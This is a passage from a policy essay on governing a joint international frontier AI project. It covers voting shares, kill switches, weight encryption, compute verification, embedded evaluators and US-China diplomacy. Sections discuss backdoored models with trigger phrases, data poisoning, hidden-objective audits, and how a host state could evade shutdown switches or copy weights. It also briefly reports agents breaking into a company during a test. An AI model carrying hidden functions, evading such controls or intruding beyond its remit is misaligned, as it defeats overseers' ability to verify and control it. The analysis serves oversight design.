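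Goldstein and Salib rely on a balance of power instead of accountability. If both countries have the best model, neither can use it to dominate the other. Each would have the motive and the experts to search the shared model for hidden functions before adapting it. But neither could see what the other did with its own version, and a government that used its version to track journalists would harm only its own citizens. The balance also fails if one country secretly builds a better model at home. The joint laboratory is supposed to remove the temptation to do this by staying ahead of everyone else, but the proposal includes no way to check that it does.

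Belfield's partnership has the weakest protection against a dominant member. He expects the American government to make the decisions, because voting could lead to deadlock or leave it outvoted. Allies would hear of plans in advance and could object or leave. Their influence would come mainly from what they supply, particularly chips and chipmaking machines. He ranks the partnership as less open to misuse than a purely national project, partly because a secret plan is harder to carry out when allies must support it. That argument is reasonable for a surprise attack but much weaker for a hidden function, which can work without the allies' knowledge or support. Belfield accepts that the partnership would concentrate power and asks for strong oversight by Congress and the courts, so restraining the United States would fall mostly to its own institutions.

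### When both governments must agree

The draft by Scher and colleagues comes closest to oversight by rivals. It requires written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors for a training run of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations. The inspectors can see all the training code and data but can't take any of it away. Either side's inspectors can refuse, so a deadlock leaves the model untrained, which is the safe outcome if the purpose is to stop dangerous development.

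Deadlock does more harm elsewhere in the agreement. A government that suspects a secret site can ask for a challenge inspection, but the council must approve it by consensus, so the United States and China could each block inspections on their own soil. In an emergency, the technical body's director can tighten the limits at once, but the change lapses after thirty days unless both governments approve it. The council can also recall the director, but its decisions require consensus, so either government could presumably block the recall of a director who served its interests.

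The other side would still learn something from a refusal. Suppose China thinks there is a 10% chance that the United States has a secret site, and that the United States would refuse an inspection 90% of the time if it had one and 30% of the time if it didn't, to protect other secrets. After a refusal, China should raise its estimate to 0.09/(0.09 + 0.27), or 25%. That might justify more spying but probably not ending the agreement.

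The agreement lets both governments use satellites and other intelligence to check on each other, and forbids them to interfere with each other's efforts. It also cancels any contract that stops employees from reporting violations, and promises asylum to employees who report them and to their families. The engineer from country B would be safer under these protections than under any other proposal. But either government would probably find them hard to honour if one of its own scientists took secrets to the other.

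### Counting Forethought's votes

Forethought's voting rules would restrain the United States less than they first appear to. Votes are in proportion to shares, and the United States would hold 52% of the shares, so it could decide every ordinary question alone. The other eight founders would hold 15% between them, or just under 2% each on average. Another 10% would go to countries in good standing, meaning those that agree not to train frontier models themselves. Later buyers could purchase the remaining 23% in stages.

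Major decisions, such as deploying a model or releasing its weights, need two-thirds of the votes. If every share carries a vote, the United States, with 52%, is about 14.7 points short, and the other founders' 15 points would just cover the gap. But shares bought by companies carry no votes. If companies bought the entire 23% available to them, only 77 points would count, and the United States would hold 52/77 of the votes, or 67.5%. It would reach two-thirds once companies held 22 of the 23 points. It might also start above two-thirds, before the later shares were sold, unless the rules counted unsold shares.

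It is also unclear whether countries in good standing would have a vote. The draft treaty ties votes to shares, but lists influence over decisions as a benefit for members only. Each country in good standing would have a tiny holding anyway. Even India, the most populous, would get only about 1%, and a board seat requires more than 1% of the investment.

| Who votes | American share of the votes | Further points needed for two-thirds |
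|---|---|---|
| All shareholders (every later buyer is a country) | 52.0% | 14.7 |
| All except countries in good standing | 57.8% | 8 |
| All except later buyers (every one is a company) | 67.5% | None |
| Founders only | 77.6% | None |

A separate rule in the main proposal, that a major decision also needs the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine, is therefore essential. The United States would have to persuade five others, and any four founders could block a major decision, although four average founders would own only 7.5% of the shares.

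The draft treaty in Forethought's appendix omits this rule and requires only two-thirds of the votes. The United States could therefore sometimes make every major decision alone, including amendments to the treaty. One of the limits Forethought wants to place on the AI is that it should not be loyal to any single country or person, which would forbid the function that the director ordered from the six engineers. The omission may be an oversight, but it could allow one member to change the limits alone and remove this one.

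The founders' rule can block a decision but can't force one. The other shareholders have at most 48% of the votes, so they can't pass anything without the United States. If the patron behind the hidden function led the American government, the other founders could refuse to deploy the model, but they couldn't vote to withdraw a model already in use. The United States would presumably also decide the budget and which engineers could see the training records, because neither is on the list of major decisions.

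### If the host seizes the computers

Forethought proposes two physical safeguards in case votes fail, though neither is in the draft treaty. Half the computers would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and the leaders of all the founding members would have access to switches that shut the computers down. If technically possible, the project would also encrypt the model weights and divide them among the founders, so that nobody could unlock them unless six founders agreed.

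Cryptographers have known how to divide a secret in this way since 1979. In the simplest version, the secret is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each government gets a different point on the line. One point reveals nothing, because lines through it can cross the axis at any height, but any two points determine the line and therefore the secret. A more complicated curve can require six points instead of two.

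If soldiers from country A took over the data centre on its territory, they could disable a switch that relies on a shutdown command by cutting the cables before the command arrived. A safer switch would use chips that stop unless they receive a fresh permit from the founders every few hours. If each permit lasted six hours, A could use the chips for at most six hours, provided its engineers couldn't alter them.

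Such a switch would also cause needless shutdowns, just as more watchers raise more false alarms. If each of nine founders had a 5% chance of needlessly halting the computers in a given year, the chance of at least one needless halt that year would be 37%. If two founders had to act together, it would be about 7%. Forethought does not specify how many founders would have to act.

Dividing the weights protects stored copies much better than a running model, because a computer ordinarily has to decrypt the weights to run the model. Some chips can keep data encrypted outside the processor, but a state with the hardware in its own laboratories has a good chance of eventually defeating that protection. Soldiers who arrived while the model was running might therefore get the weights without anyone's permission.

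The other eight founders would still have half of the computers and could together unlock the stored copies. They could also stop supplying A with chips and chipmaking machines, but an embargo takes months to have much effect, and A could start using the stolen model on other computers immediately. The likely result is a race between A and its former partners. That is better for them than an immediate victory for A, but the project was meant to prevent such a race.

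### Copies and speed

Goldstein and Salib regard the ease of copying AI as an advantage, since a country that has fallen behind can catch up at once if the leader shares its model. But it is a serious problem for a board that wants to enforce its decisions. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and could be sent elsewhere in about 27 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits per second. The agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues gives a government 24 hours to admit inspectors to a suspected site. Officials may search departing vehicles in the meantime, which should stop anyone from removing thousands of chips but not from transmitting the model's weights.

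Limiting the connection to 10 megabits per second would make the same copy take more than 18 days, giving monitors time to notice it. The limit would work well against a dishonest director but poorly against a host government, which could carry out the disks.

AI development may also move too fast for a board of diplomats to keep up. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). At twice the earlier pace, models would improve as much in the three months between a board's quarterly meetings as they used to in six.

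Members could keep officials on site who can halt work between meetings, or have approvals expire automatically. But members have to leave more to the staff as the work moves faster.

### What the United States and China could check

In November 2026, researchers from the United States, China and Britain took up this problem in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a paper for the Safe AI Forum (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). They discuss how to turn broad goals into specific claims that one country can check about another. They describe three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, and caution that the methods vary in maturity and need more research and testing.

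The agreement by Scher and colleagues would use resident inspectors for oversight. Protected whistleblowers could also provide it. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the United Nations' scientific advisers, lists them alongside software and hardware methods and warns that AI developers' reports about themselves can't replace outside checks.

A country could use proofs to show that it had obeyed a rule without revealing its secrets. An article in Lawfare explains how country A could run an agreed program on its private data and give country B a result that B can verify. For example, the program might add up the operations used in a training run and report only that the total was below the limit. Dong's *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published on Tsinghua University's website, makes a similar case from the Chinese side for records that nobody can secretly alter and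 proofs that don't disclose the weights. So specialists on both sides see a way around the spying problem that damaged the inspections in Iraq. But a proof covers only what it was designed to check, so proving that a training run was small does not show that the model has no hidden function.

Infrastructure is the easiest part of an AI project to monitor, because large data centres and their power supplies are hard to hide. An article in War on the Rocks suggests monitoring computing power first for this reason, and compares the problem to that of the 1963 nuclear test ban. That treaty left out underground tests because verifying a ban on them would have required intrusive inspection.

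*How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of verification methods, relies on an estimate that governments could detect a hidden site with the computing power of about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. It acknowledges that the estimate comes from a single analysis and that nobody has established the smallest site they could detect.

How reassuring this is depends on the limit governments want to enforce. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Suppose a secret site has 5,000 of them, half the number in the estimate, and runs them at half their rated speed. It would reach the 10²⁴ limit set by Scher and colleagues in under five days, but would need almost thirteen years to reach Forethought's 10²⁷. Detecting large sites is therefore probably enough to enforce Forethought's limit but not the stricter one. To address this, Scher and colleagues would require every group of more than 16 H100s to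 be in a declared facility. At the same speed, 16 chips would take about four years to reach the 10²⁴ limit, but enforcing this rule would require inspectors to track very small groups of chips all over the world.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* concluded in July 2025 that, with serious effort, governments could verify compliance with rules on AI in data centres within a few years. *How to Catch a GPU* does not cover two difficult questions: how the United States and China would confirm that each was enforcing the rules at home, and what should happen after one caught the other cheating.

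### Hidden instructions

Verifying the amount of computing power is much easier than finding out what a model has learned to do. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) compares the problem with a Cold War treaty that banned one Soviet missile, the SS-20, but allowed another that looked the same from outside. Inspectors could tell them apart because instruments could measure differences between their warheads. AI has no equivalent measurement. Researchers can partly trace how a model works inside, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

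Testing alone could easily miss the function that the director ordered. Suppose it starts copying papers only when it sees an exact sequence of five words from a vocabulary of 50,000. There are about 3 × 10²³ such sequences, so an inspector who tried a million every second would need about ten billion years to get through them all.

Searching the training data is more promising, but still difficult. In October 2025 researchers at Anthropic and two British institutes reported that about 250 planted documents were enough to give models of various sizes a simple hidden behaviour. If 250 of these were scattered among a billion documents, an inspector who read 100,000 at random would have a 2.5% chance of seeing at least one. An AI system could read all billion documents, but it would need some idea of what to look for, and the inspector would have to trust the system.

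Monitors' ability to detect a hidden objective in a model depends greatly on their access to it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a concealed aim and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams that could examine the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only use the model as a customer would, failed. The experiment was small, and every team knew there was something to find. But it suggests that the engineer from country B would have a fair chance of finding a concealed aim if she could see the weights and data, and a poor one if the director only let her put questions to the finished model.

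### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In late 2026 two American AI companies let outside evaluators work on their premises. One reason, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), is that tests of a finished model come too late. Apollo, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, cites a July 2026 test in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, long before any release. Companies had also pledged to work with outside evaluators under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

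Anthropic went further in giving access. On 15 October, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR staff were getting access similar to that of employees. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), there were six of them, and Anthropic can't veto their reports. But it can require them to remove some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

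The first major report showed how much a company's power to remove evidence matters. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data, and took no payment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that the evaluators could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic said the material could help other AI developers. METR had kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made cuts and whether its findings depended on the removed material, and it published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss.

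Readers of the METR report must therefore take much of it on trust, but they know this. The public version of the 2002 estimate on Iraq was worse, because it left out the agencies' dissents without any notice of the omission. A joint AI body could give every member's inspectors the same right to disclose that they had been censored.

OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot appeared much more restrictive. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four groups, each with an agreed subject: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

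Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine the controls on them, and they may explain publicly what limits they worked under (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilot and the choice of evaluators but argues that it falls short of Altman's pledge.

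Monitors who check only an agreed subject can miss other wrongdoing, as the UN committee did when it checked Iraqi contracts for weapons parts and overlooked the bribes. An evaluator assigned to study whether a model deceives its developers may have no reason to examine what the developers secretly asked it to do.

OpenAI and Anthropic set a small precedent for direct inspection between rivals in the summer of 2025, when they ran their own safety tests on each other's publicly available models and published the results. Each found weaknesses in the other's models. But neither could see the other's training data, so they were in a position more like the fourth team's in the hidden-aim experiment than the other three teams'.

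### Why companies are only an analogy

The evaluators have less power than a member government would have in a joint body, where it could withhold money and vote against the director. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that they are not a real check, because Anthropic could withdraw any authority it gives them. A bank can't dismiss its regulator, though Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared the arrangement to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges also doubts METR's independence, quoting its own statement that some of its staff have close social ties to people at AI companies. In Bovens's terms, METR can get information and pass judgment, but any consequences have to come from customers, investors or the government.

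On the other hand, the evaluators are much easier to trust with secrets than a joint AI body's inspectors would be. METR doesn't build frontier models, so it has little use for the information that Anthropic removed from its report. Inspectors in a joint body would work for the competitors that each member wanted to keep its methods from. If a company removes most of the best evidence from a public report to protect itself from commercial rivals, a government would probably be stricter about what its military rival's engineers could see during an inspection.

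Both companies are also in the United States, where courts can enforce a contract and a legislature could make the access compulsory, whereas nobody can compel a state that changes its mind. The pilots are good evidence that outsiders can work inside a frontier laboratory without stopping its work, and that they will negotiate hard for the right to describe their own limits. They offer almost no evidence of how China would treat American inspectors, or how the United States would treat Chinese ones.

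### Where diplomacy stood in late 2026

Support for some form of international body had grown within the industry. In *Built for broad benefit*, published in June 2026, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, repeated the company's view that an international organisation should eventually coordinate the leading AI projects and be able to slow frontier development when necessary. In July more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the American government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. Amodo points out in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* that verification technology would let the two countries slow down together without simply trusting each other. These statements support supervision more clearly than a shared laboratory. The companies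 also have an interest in the outcome, since a joint government project might replace them or become their largest customer.

The US-China dialogue on AI came out of the May 2026 summit between Presidents Trump and Xi in Beijing. China announced it as a formal result of the summit, but Washington issued no matching statement, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. The Center for American Progress urged the two presidents to issue a joint statement after a meeting planned for September.

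Most suggestions for the talks were modest. The Carnegie Endowment recommended sharing ways to test for dangerous abilities, such as discovering new pathogens or escaping human control, and leaving less sensitive subjects to unofficial meetings. The Institute for Progress wanted the two governments to write joint guidelines on rapid AI progress and start preparing ways to verify them. Both measures would help create the shared methods that inspectors would need, though neither would let Chinese inspectors into American data centres.

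On 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight. A year is very short for a treaty. Negotiating Intelsat's permanent agreement took more than two years, with far less at stake and no need for countries to inspect one another's most valuable secrets. Scher and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that governments did not yet have the political will for their proposed agreement, so they suggested reaching it in stages, beginning with transparency and confidence-building measures and leaving limits on training until later.
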